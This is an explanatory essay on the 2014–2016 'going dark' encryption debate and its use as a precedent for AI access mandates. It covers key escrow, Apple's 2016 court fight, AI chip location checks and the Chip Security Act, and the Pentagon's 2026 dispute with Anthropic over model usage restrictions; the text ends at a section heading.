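# The Second Crypto Wars and the "Going Dark" Debate as a Precedent for AI Access Mandates

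## What the FBI asked for and how the dispute unfolded

The "going dark" debate, which peaked between 2014 and 2016, was a dispute in the United States over whether technology companies must be able to open their customers' encrypted phones and messages for the police. "Going dark" was the FBI's phrase for having the legal authority to obtain evidence but lacking the technical ability to read it. The bureau wanted guaranteed "exceptional access", security researchers' term for a way for the state to read encrypted data without the users intending to allow it. Apple, Google and many academic cryptographers resisted. A similar fight in the 1990s had become known as the Crypto Wars, so this one is often called the second. Neither Congress nor an appeals court settled it, and people now cite it when governments seek comparable powers over AI chips and models.

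### What changed in 2014

Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long secret number, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Police access therefore depends on who has the key. Many email and cloud storage companies encrypt their customers' data but keep a key, so they can give police readable data in response to a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys, so the company has nothing readable to hand over.

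*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a critique of exceptional access by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, describes the usual design for encrypting a phone's storage. The phone encrypts its storage with a random key, then encrypts that key with a second one derived from the owner's passcode, often mixed with an identifier unique to the device. Because a short passcode is easy to guess, the iPhone of the time had a tamper-resistant processor that allowed only one guess every 80 milliseconds.

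In September 2014 Apple released iOS 8, phone software that encrypted most of the data on a device under the owner's passcode. Apple said in a statement quoted in Time's *Apple* (2014) that it "cannot bypass your passcode" and so could not carry out warrants for data on those phones. It could still access data in iCloud, its online storage service. Google promised the same "encryption by default" for Android 5.0 in *A sweet Lollipop, with a kevlar wrapping* (2014). According to TechRadar's *Google relaxes mandatory Android Lollipop encryption policy*, Google later changed default encryption from a requirement on phone manufacturers to something "very strongly recommended", so the change came more slowly to Android than the announcements suggested.

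### The Clipper Chip and CALEA

The government had tried to prevent this problem once before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip built around key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key, or an equivalent key, for later use by the state. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains that before each conversation the chip sent a 128-bit block of data containing its serial number, the key for that conversation (itself encrypted with a key unique to the chip) and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that let the receiving chip verify the block. Agents with a wiretap order would read the serial number, collect the two halves of the chip's own key from two escrow agencies, and decrypt the conversation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that the checksum was far too short. It had only 65,536 possible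 values, so a user could try fake blocks until the other chip accepted one, and then use the chip's strong encryption with an escrow block that was useless to the police. By about 2000 the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export controls that had been its main source of leverage. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw that often gets the credit for ending it, because a database of everyone's keys was too attractive a target and the chip made people buy hardware for something that software could do almost for free. Abelson and colleagues point instead to pressure from industry and resistance from the European Union.

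A narrower measure did become law. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires telecommunications carriers to build wiretap capability into their networks. *Encryption and the "Going Dark" Debate*, a January 2017 Congressional Research Service report, describes three important limits on the act. Officials may not use it to dictate a specific design. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. The act also does not apply to "information services", though the Federal Communications Commission later extended it to certain broadband and internet telephone providers. CALEA therefore did not require the maker of a messaging app to decrypt messages if it held no keys, both because the app was an information service and because the maker lacked the information needed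 to decrypt them.

### Comey's case for a law

FBI director James Comey discussed that gap in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on October 16, 2014. In *Going Dark*, Comey (2014) divided the problem into "data in motion", such as calls, emails and live chats that investigators want to intercept as they happen, and "data at rest", such as photos and messages stored on a device.

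The FBI's complaint about data in motion was mostly about CALEA. The act was twenty years old, and most of the thousands of companies that now offered some way to communicate had no duty to make interception possible. If a suspect switched from a phone network to Wi-Fi, or from one app to another, the FBI might be unable to continue a wiretap that a judge had approved. Some companies wanted to help but had never built the means to do so. Comey insisted that the FBI was not asking for more authority to intercept, only for the ability to use the authority it had.

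Default encryption made access to data at rest a more pressing issue. Comey compared an encrypted phone to a closet that nobody could open, even with a proper court order, and thought it wrong for the market to create such a thing without a public debate. I think most critics would concede that this part of the speech is the hardest to dismiss, since under American law a search warrant has never depended on the consent of the person searched.

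Comey also argued that the obvious alternatives were inadequate. Metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where) does not include what anyone said, and it takes time to obtain. Cloud backups leave out part of what is on a phone, and the people with the most to hide are the most likely to switch them off. Guessing the passcode may fail because some devices erase the key after too many wrong attempts. Comey doubted that the law allowed the government to force suspects to reveal the passcode, and asked whether a child predator would choose 30 days in jail for contempt or a 30-year sentence.

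Comey rejected the term "back door" and said the FBI wanted to use "the front door, with clarity and transparency", meaning a known route that courts would supervise. He granted that attackers would look for weaknesses in any system, but saw this as a reason to design the access in from the start rather than patch it in after a warrant arrived. He ended the speech by asking for a "regulatory or legislative fix" that would hold all communication services to the same standard.

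Comey's speech did not settle what companies would have to build or how often encryption had stopped an investigation. Abelson and colleagues complained the following summer that law enforcement had still not stated its requirements fully enough for anyone to analyze them, and that Comey's remarks about the front door were as close as it had come. To illustrate the problem, Comey described a murdered 12-year-old in Louisiana, a toddler's death in Los Angeles, a heroin ring in Kansas City, a fatal hit-and-run in Sacramento and a group of Kansas teenagers whom phone data cleared of rape. In every one, as Comey acknowledged, investigators "had access to the evidence we needed". The examples are good evidence that the contents of a phone can decide a case, but they don't show how many cases encryption had already spoiled.

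### How much evidence had the police lost?

The FBI had made a similar prediction before, and it had been badly wrong. In 1992, Abelson and colleagues recount, the bureau's Advanced Telephony Unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all of them might be useless. Since 2001, federal courts have counted the wiretaps that encountered encryption, and for the first decade no jurisdiction reported any in which it kept officials from the plain text. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2012* lists the first four. At the height of the dispute, *Wiretap Report 2015* listed only 11 unreadable wiretaps out of 4,148.

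Blaze argued that encryption is very good at preventing mass interception but much less good at protecting a particular target, because the readable text, or the key to it, usually exists on some computer that investigators can reach by other means. Abelson and colleagues went further, arguing that the police had far better surveillance capabilities in 2015 than in the early 1990s.

These numbers have since changed a great deal.

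| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Encryption encountered | Could not be decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 22 (7 from earlier years) | 4 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 |

The 2023 row comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) and the last one from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Encryption defeated about 0.3% of authorized wiretaps in 2015 and about 28% in 2025. The 2025 figure may well be too low, because prosecutors had not yet filed reports on 329 wiretaps. Every row also leaves out cases in which investigators knew that encryption would defeat them and never applied for a wiretap, as the Congressional Research Service noted in 2017. On the other hand, a wiretap with some unreadable messages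 may still have produced useful calls or records. The 1992 forecast still has not come true, but the reassuring figures from 2010 and 2015 no longer describe the present.

There is no comparable data series for locked phones, and the FBI damaged its own case by trying to supply one. Officials admitted early on that they lacked numbers. Amy Hess, the bureau's head of science and technology, said at a debate covered by The Intercept (2015), "We've done a really bad job collecting empirical data." Comey later reported 650 inaccessible devices for fiscal 2016. The figure jumped to about 7,775 for fiscal 2017, which Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, said was more than half of the phones the FBI had collected.

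In May 2018 the bureau admitted that the larger number was wrong. According to NPR, a new method introduced in April 2016 drew on three databases and counted the same phones repeatedly. The Washington Post put the real total between 1,000 and 2,000, and *Why Jimmy Can't Count* (Pfefferkorn, 2018) gives a provisional figure of about 1,200. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer at Stanford and a critic of the FBI's position, also relays a report that a contractor had counted encrypted apps and files as devices. The bureau had cited the inflated number in seeking $21.6 million for its work on going dark. Pfefferkorn suspects that people who wanted the number to be high did not check it carefully, which is plausible but unproven. The problem is smaller than the bureau had claimed but perhaps still growing, since 1,200 is nearly twice the 650 of the year before. That comparison is shaky, though, because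 the two counts used different methods.

Totals like these also miss part of the FBI's argument. An investigator needs evidence for a particular case, and a wealth of location records and social media posts may not contain it. Brittany Mills was killed at home in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in April 2015. Police obtained call records and a cloud backup, but the last backup was two months old, and her iPhone stayed locked. Neither the police nor their critics can show whether the missing two months of data would have identified the killer.

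Comey's favorite example was weaker. On the morning of the May 2015 attack on an event in Garland, Texas, one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas, and the FBI could not read them. But the FBI knew from metadata that the two were in contact, and it had learned of the gunman's interest in the event. It warned the local police that morning. The content of the messages might have told investigators more, but they had useful information without it.

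### The end of the push for legislation

Comey and Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, argued their case before the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2015, but support for a law was weak inside the administration. An expert group appointed by President Obama to review intelligence practices had already advised the government not to undermine commercial encryption in any way. The National Security Council then drafted a paper with three options, ranging from rejecting a mandate outright to staying undecided while talks went on. None involved asking Congress for a mandate right away. The administration reportedly decided against seeking one at a Cabinet meeting on October 1, 2015. A week later, Comey told a Senate committee that the administration would not pursue "a legislative remedy now", as quoted in HotHardware's *Obama Administration Won't Force Tech Firms To Decrypt User Data*.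 The government would keep talking to the companies. It also asked for an extra $38.3 million for the FBI's own tools for getting into devices.

Terrorist attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, California, revived the idea within weeks, and a locked iPhone from the second attack led to a court fight between the FBI and Apple. In April 2016 Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft bill called the Compliance with Court Orders Act. It would have required a company that received a court order to deliver the data in readable form, or help the government get it, if the company's own product had made the data unreadable. The draft disclaimed any power to require a particular design, but a company without the keys could not have complied, so the bill would in effect have forbidden the design Apple had just adopted.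 It would also have dropped the exception in CALEA for carriers that cannot decrypt. The White House did not endorse the draft, and the two senators never formally introduced it.

The question of what a state may require a technology company to build, hand over or withhold has since come back with AI. Four measures invite comparison with the encryption dispute:

- controls built into AI chips;
- orders that a company supply an AI model or change it;
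- government testing of models;
- limits on who may use a model or hold its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model and let whoever has a copy run it.

An AI access mandate is a legal requirement that a company give the state access or control that the state would not otherwise have. Companies can also agree to some of these measures voluntarily, such as testing.

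## Building government access into a product: encryption keys and AI chips

Comey asked for access without proposing a design, so Abelson and colleagues had to pick one to analyze. They chose key escrow, the idea behind the Clipper Chip, and worked out what it would mean for the messaging apps and phones of 2015. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has since cited the Clipper Chip's history to argue against proposals to build controls into its products.

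### How key escrow works and where it breaks

A messaging app can encrypt each message with a fresh random key, then encrypt that key with the recipient's public key. Anyone can encrypt something with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. With escrow, the app also encrypts the message key with an escrow agent's public key and sends both encrypted copies along with the message. Police who intercept the message take it to the agent, who decrypts the second copy of the message key. The agent doesn't need a database of message keys because the same private key can decrypt all of them.

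That convenience conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of agreeing on a new key for each exchange and deleting it afterwards. The long-term keys then only prove who is talking to whom, so an intruder who steals them cannot read old messages and can read new ones only by interfering with each exchange as it happens. An escrow agent must be able to open old messages, so anyone who steals the agent's key can open them too. The agent could change keys every month, but would have to keep the old ones for as long as the police might want to look back. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that if the police need access to the past year's messages, a year's worth of messages is at risk. They concluded that every known form of escrow was incompatible with forward secrecy.

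Key escrow also creates a less obvious risk of forgery. Many systems use authenticated encryption, in which the same key hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it. Anyone who gets that key out of escrow can write messages as well as read them, and the recipient's device will accept the fakes as genuine. Designers could go back to using separate keys, as in the 1990s, but this would double the computing work and leave more room for mistakes.

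Someone also has to hold the escrow keys. The FBI might do it for messages within the United States, but French and German companies would have little reason to use a system that let the US government read their messages when they could buy a local one. Messages between the United States and China would need either two escrow agents or one that both governments trusted. An app could choose which government gets access based on the user's location, but users can fake their location, and criminals could get their software from a country that stayed out of the scheme. Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle.

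Government access to phones is also hard to build, though it looks easier because many employers already keep spare keys to their staff's laptops. In a scenario considered by Abelson and colleagues, an officer with a warrant reads an identifying number from a seized phone and asks the manufacturer to unlock it or supply a key. The manufacturer then has to recognize genuine requests from thousands of agencies around the world and make sure that each agency lawfully holds the phone. If police keys are installed on the phones instead, a stolen key is hard to replace. An FBI key on every phone sold in the United States also would not unlock a phone that a foreign visitor brought in, and requiring travelers to load keys at the border would let border guards everywhere install malware.

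The argument against exceptional access rests on four features of these systems:

- Someone keeps a powerful secret ready for rapid use. Security engineers would normally store such a key offline or split it among several people, but that is too slow for police who want quick answers.
- The police use the access covertly, which makes it hard to test.
- Many agencies and countries share the access, so an intruder has many people to trick, bribe or hack.
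- The duty reaches very many products, made by hundreds of thousands of developers, most of whom have never built a wiretap.

### The record of built-in wiretaps

Nobody had built key escrow on that scale, so the evidence came from telephone switches with wiretap functions. In 2003 Vodafone Greece upgraded an Ericsson switch, and the upgrade added interception software. Vodafone had not bought this software, so it lacked the auditing features that went with it. Someone switched the software on and wiretapped 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The wiretapping was discovered only because some text messages went astray. At Telecom Italia, according to Abelson and colleagues, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. The National Security Agency examined switches built to comply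 with wiretap mandates and found security problems in every one submitted to it.

A bigger case involved Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that Chinese hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records, and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The statement does not confirm that they got in through the carriers' wiretap equipment or used it to listen to calls. A month later CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, the technology that had worried Comey.

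These cases are strong evidence that access systems attract capable intruders and that a company can fail to notice break-ins for a long time. They are weaker evidence about escrow, because telephone switches handle calls in readable form, while someone who broke into an escrowed messaging system would need the escrow agent's key as well as the messages. A full assessment would also count the crimes police solved with the same equipment.

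### A narrower design for seized phones

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, showed in 2018 that a design could avoid some of the four features that critics of the FBI often attributed to every form of access. Ozzie's scheme, called Clear, covers only phones that the police physically hold. The manufacturer puts a public key on every phone and keeps the matching private key in a vault. Each phone encrypts its own passcode with the public key and stores the result. Police with a warrant make the phone display the encrypted passcode and send it to the manufacturer, which decrypts it and sends the passcode back. Unlocking a phone this way permanently freezes its contents, so the police cannot plant evidence and the owner can tell what has happened. Clear gives nobody a way to intercept messages in transit, and it preserves their forward secrecy. Ozzie also argued that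 phone makers already protect similarly valuable keys, which they use to sign software updates.

Several cryptographers answered that a company signs updates only occasionally, but would have to use the unlocking key every day, for police departments all over the world. Each request is an opportunity for fraud. The cryptographer Eran Tromer described how an attacker who has stolen a phone could build a lookalike that displays the stolen phone's encrypted passcode, then arrange for the police to seize the lookalike. The police get a warrant, the manufacturer decrypts the passcode, and when an officer types it in, the lookalike transmits it to the attacker. This attack is elaborate and opens only one phone, and a better protocol might prevent it. Theft of the unlocking key would be more serious, because the thief could use it on any phone from that manufacturer they got hold of. Ozzie's design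 removes the covert use and greatly reduces the number of products involved, but it still relies on a powerful secret that many agencies would ask the manufacturer to use.

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that applies end-to-end encryption to most of what a customer stores in iCloud. The Washington Post, which revealed the order in February, reported that it covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the setting from the UK instead of building the access. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order in September, limited to British users' data. As of October 2025 Apple was still not offering the setting to new British users.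 They had to use ordinary iCloud storage, most of which Apple can open under a warrant, so the government had gained some of the access it wanted without Apple building anything.

### Checking where a chip is

The proposals for AI chips respond to a different problem, which is smuggling. The United States bars sales of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers buy them through shell companies in third countries and ship them on. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas carrying copied serial-number stickers.

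A location check that uses timed signals is harder to fool with a sticker. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay puts an upper limit on the distance. If the round trip between a chip and a server in Kuala Lumpur takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers away. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning would not work because the signals are too weak inside data centers and easy to fake.

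Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' new firmware (their built-in software) and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. A rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. But the method cannot locate a chip that is still in a crate, and smugglers often divert chips in transit. Smugglers can also reroute the signal over a longer path, which makes the chip look farther away and its location less certain. Making a chip look closer is harder, since no signal can travel faster than light, but a fast private line could defeat a check that assumes ordinary internet delays. An intruder who controlled a landmark could falsify the timings.

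A remote off-switch would stop a chip from running, whereas a location check only tells officials that the chip may have moved, and they have to investigate while it keeps running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes checks that tell an outside authority where a chip is from designs in which the chip restricts its own operation in a forbidden place. Politicians have sometimes combined the two. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, told Reuters about a plan to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*).

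### Is it the Clipper Chip again?

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and Foster cosponsored in the House, adopted the proposal to track chips. That summer China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely.

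Nvidia replied to both governments in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It denied that its chips had any such features and argued that they never should, because a single control that can disable a chip is "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main historical example was the Clipper Chip, which it said had created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit and destroyed users' confidence. The example is less apt than it sounds, because the flaw that Blaze found let users escape government surveillance but did not let hackers listen in. More importantly, Nvidia argued against remote disabling and said little about a check that only reports a location.

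CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, addressed that gap in *The Chip Security Act*. The group replied that the Clipper Chip existed to expose the content of conversations, whereas a timed signal locates a chip to within about 50 miles and discloses nothing about what it computes. A software update can add the check, and the owner knows about it. The group also quoted a clause that bars reading the act as requiring anything that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

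The reply is convincing about location checks but goes too far in saying the act forbids kill switches. The act merely does not require them, so manufacturers remain free to add them, and other laws are unaffected. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points to another provision, which orders a study of whether to add further mechanisms, possibly including ones that slow a chip down or shut it off. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 still lets the Commerce Department require "enhanced" mechanisms after such a study. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, notes that this version also bars required mechanisms from affecting how chips function. That should rule out a mandatory off-switch, though Congress could later delete the clause.

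The CAIS Action Fund's promise that companies would keep the location data unless they found evidence of smuggling also seems doubtful. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which calls for a report to the government whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. Commerce could also keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. This information still reveals far less than the content of a message, but the bill gives the government a larger role than the group described.

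### From optional software to a possible law

In December 2025, Free Malaysia Today reported that Nvidia was building its own location check, optional software that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said that the servers could receive data from a chip but not send commands to it, and that the company would publish the software's code for outsiders to inspect. Because installation is optional, the software is of limited use against smugglers, who have good reason not to install it.

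On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power) outside the United States to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress the next day. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, and it lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US export auditors. It remains optional for other customers, and Nvidia set the new requirement itself, so the requirement is not an AI access mandate.

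The bill may soon create one. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders had not released the final text as of December 4. Under the March version, Commerce would have up to a year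 after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and could choose on-site inspections instead of timed signals.

### How far the argument against escrow applies to chips

Location checks share little with key escrow. Each chip's secret key proves the chip's identity and unlocks no one's data, so a thief who extracted it could fake only that chip's location. The landmark servers and their records are a more tempting target, since any intelligence service would like to know where the world's advanced chips are, but a break-in there would not expose what the chips had computed. The checks work without secrecy, so outside researchers can test them. They also involve only a handful of manufacturers, whereas Abelson and colleagues were worried about hundreds of thousands of developers.

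The old argument about jurisdiction does carry over to AI chips. The chips are in other countries, whose governments may dislike reports to Washington or demand reports of their own, and the industry warns that buyers could turn to Huawei. Early signs are mixed. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that new export rules were putting properly vetted customers through another layer of compliance, and that it was too early to know whether business would slow. But his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped those customers get approval.

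An off-switch is much closer to escrow. A chip has to recognize a genuine shutdown command, so someone must keep the key that signs such commands and be able to access it quickly in an emergency. Foster's idea of chips that boot only with a valid license would avoid the need for a shutdown command, but an attack on the licensing system or a clerical error could keep whole data centers from restarting. Having few manufacturers helps less here because, although it makes the design easier to examine, one flaw could affect every chip of a given model, and repairing hardware already in use is often impractical. A government could announce the switch openly, but few operators would offer a working data center for a realistic test. Other countries would also have far more reason to object if a foreign power could halt their computers than if it only knew where those computers were.

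Abelson and colleagues compared exceptional access to a rule that every airplane must be controllable from the ground, which would be useful in a hijacking but so dangerous that no one seriously considers it. The comparison suits an off-switch better than escrow. But misuse of an off-switch would be obvious at once, while misuse of a stolen escrow key could go unnoticed, as the wiretaps in Greece did for ten months.

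## Ordering a company to change its product: Apple in 2016 and Anthropic in 2026

Key escrow and chip controls would build government access into a product before it is sold. In February 2016 the FBI instead asked a court to make Apple write new software for a phone that agents already held. Ten years later the Pentagon threatened to use a different law to get an AI model without its developer's restrictions. Neither dispute has produced a binding ruling on whether the government can make a company change its product.

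### The order to Apple

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized Farook's iPhone 5c the next day. Farook's employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to a search, but didn't know the passcode. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it imposed increasingly long waits between them.

On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California, having heard only from the government, ordered Apple to supply software that would

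- bypass or disable the auto-erase feature;
- let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection, instead of tapping them in by hand;
- add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself needed.

The software had to come from Apple because an iPhone rejects system software without Apple's digital signature. Under the order, Apple would tie the software to that phone's unique identifier so that it would not run on any other phone. Apple could also keep the phone on its own premises and give the FBI remote access to try passcodes.

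The FBI would guess the passcode itself, so Apple did not have to decrypt anything. The FBI's chances depended on the type and length of the passcode. At 80 milliseconds a guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes about 13 minutes, and trying all million six-digit codes takes about 22 hours. Six characters drawn from lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, which would take 5.5 years to try. On average, the right code turns up halfway through. Farook's passcode was numeric, so the software would probably have worked within a day, but it would have been little help against a long password.

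### The All Writs Act and the arguments on each side

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their lawful powers, provided the orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). FBI agents investigating illegal gambling wanted to install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed from a phone, and the telephone company refused to lend them the lines they needed to do it discreetly. The Supreme Court upheld an order that made the company help. It considered how closely the company was connected to the matter (the suspects were using its lines), how heavy the burden was (the work was slight and paid for), and whether the agents could manage without the company (they had no other practical way). The Court also saw signs that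 Congress approved of pen registers.

Government lawyers argued that Apple's case fit this test. Apple had made the phone, still controlled what software could run on it, and wrote software as part of its regular business. The request covered one phone, whose owner had consented, and Apple could destroy the program afterward. The lawyers also told the court that the FBI could not get into the phone without Apple's help.

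Apple estimated that producing the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. That is a small burden for a company of Apple's size, and Apple's better argument was about the orders that would follow. Other prosecutors also had locked phones, including about 200 in the Manhattan district attorney's office alone, and Comey conceded to Congress that other courts might look to the outcome. If more orders followed, Apple would need a permanent team to produce such software, and would have to either guard it forever or keep rebuilding it. The order restricted the software to a single phone, which would limit the harm from a stolen copy but not the number of later orders.

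Apple also argued that because CALEA limits what the government can demand of companies, and Congress had declined to extend it, a court should not use a general statute from 1789 to fill the gap. The government replied that inaction by Congress is not a prohibition. Finally, Apple argued on free speech grounds that making its engineers write and sign code they considered dangerous would force the company to express a view it rejected, since courts had treated computer code as a form of expression. The government answered that the code had a purely practical function and that no one outside Apple and the FBI would read it.

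On February 29, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein ruled for Apple in a New York drug case. The government wanted Apple's help extracting data from an older iPhone, which Apple could do without writing a new operating system. Orenstein refused to order even this. He saw the request as a bid for a power "that Congress chose not to confer" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The ruling bound no other court, and the government dropped its appeal in April after someone supplied the passcode.

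### How the FBI got in without Apple

The California case ended even more abruptly. On March 21, the day before a scheduled hearing, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they reported that the method had worked and asked the judge to withdraw the order.

This looked suspicious, since Comey had told Congress on February 9 and March 1 that the FBI could not open the phone. Amy Hess, the FBI's head of science and technology, later worried that officials had known of a method and let the bureau's leaders testify that there was none. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found no evidence of that. The FBI had no working technique when Comey testified or when prosecutors first went to court, so their statements were not inaccurate at the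 time.

But the FBI had not asked all its own experts. The unit that gets evidence from seized devices led the search. The chief of a separate group, the Remote Operations Unit, which worked mainly with national security tools, told investigators that nobody had asked for its help. The chief understood that there was a "line in the sand" against using classified techniques in criminal cases, and started calling vendors only after another official asked at a managers' meeting on February 11 whether anyone had any kind of solution. One vendor had been working on the problem for many months and was almost 90% finished. The chief asked it to hurry, and it demonstrated the method to FBI leaders on March 20. The head of the unit that had led the search believed that a senior engineer had already consulted everyone, but could not confirm that this included the Remote Operations Unit. According to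 the Remote Operations Unit's chief, that official "was definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could not continue.

The findings clear Comey of misleading Congress, but they weaken the government's claim of necessity, one of the three parts of the *New York Telephone* test. Prosecutors sincerely told a court that only Apple could help, but a colleague had begun asking vendors five days earlier. If the vendor had taken a few months longer, a judge might have set a lasting precedent on a mistaken premise.

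Buying a way into a phone has advantages over a mandate. A purchased method exploits a flaw that already exists, so the manufacturer does not have to create one in everybody's phone, and the cost encourages police to save it for important cases. Senator Feinstein later said the San Bernardino method cost $900,000. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the vendor was Azimuth Security, a small Australian company.

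It is not a complete substitute, though. Comey said the method worked on only a narrow range of phones, and a manufacturer can fix a flaw at any time with an update. Small police departments may not be able to afford the best tools. The government also has a reason to leave flaws unrepaired, which exposes everyone else who owns the same device. The FBI did not tell Apple how the method worked, and said it had not bought the technical details needed to submit the flaw for a government review of whether to disclose it.

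No appeals court ruled on the order. It remains unclear whether a court can use the All Writs Act to make a company write software that defeats the security of its own products, how much work the court can demand, and whether requiring a company to write code is compelled speech.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has supplied American intelligence and defense agencies since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit Anthropic later brought, sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon used Claude Gov models, made for national security customers, under a usage policy looser than the public one. That policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,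 in which a weapon could select and strike a target without a person deciding.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct private production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

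The Pentagon's case is that a supplier should not add its own limits on military operations. Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and voters can hold elected leaders responsible for military decisions, but they can't do the same to a supplier. Commanders also can't plan around a tool whose maker may refuse a request during a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits only if officials called the company in real time to ask. Hegseth added that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

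On February 26, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access requested. He argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can infer about Americans, so "lawful" was too weak a limit, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons on its own. He agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

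The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The objection to a supplier's veto is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to forbid that.

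### What the Defense Production Act could compel

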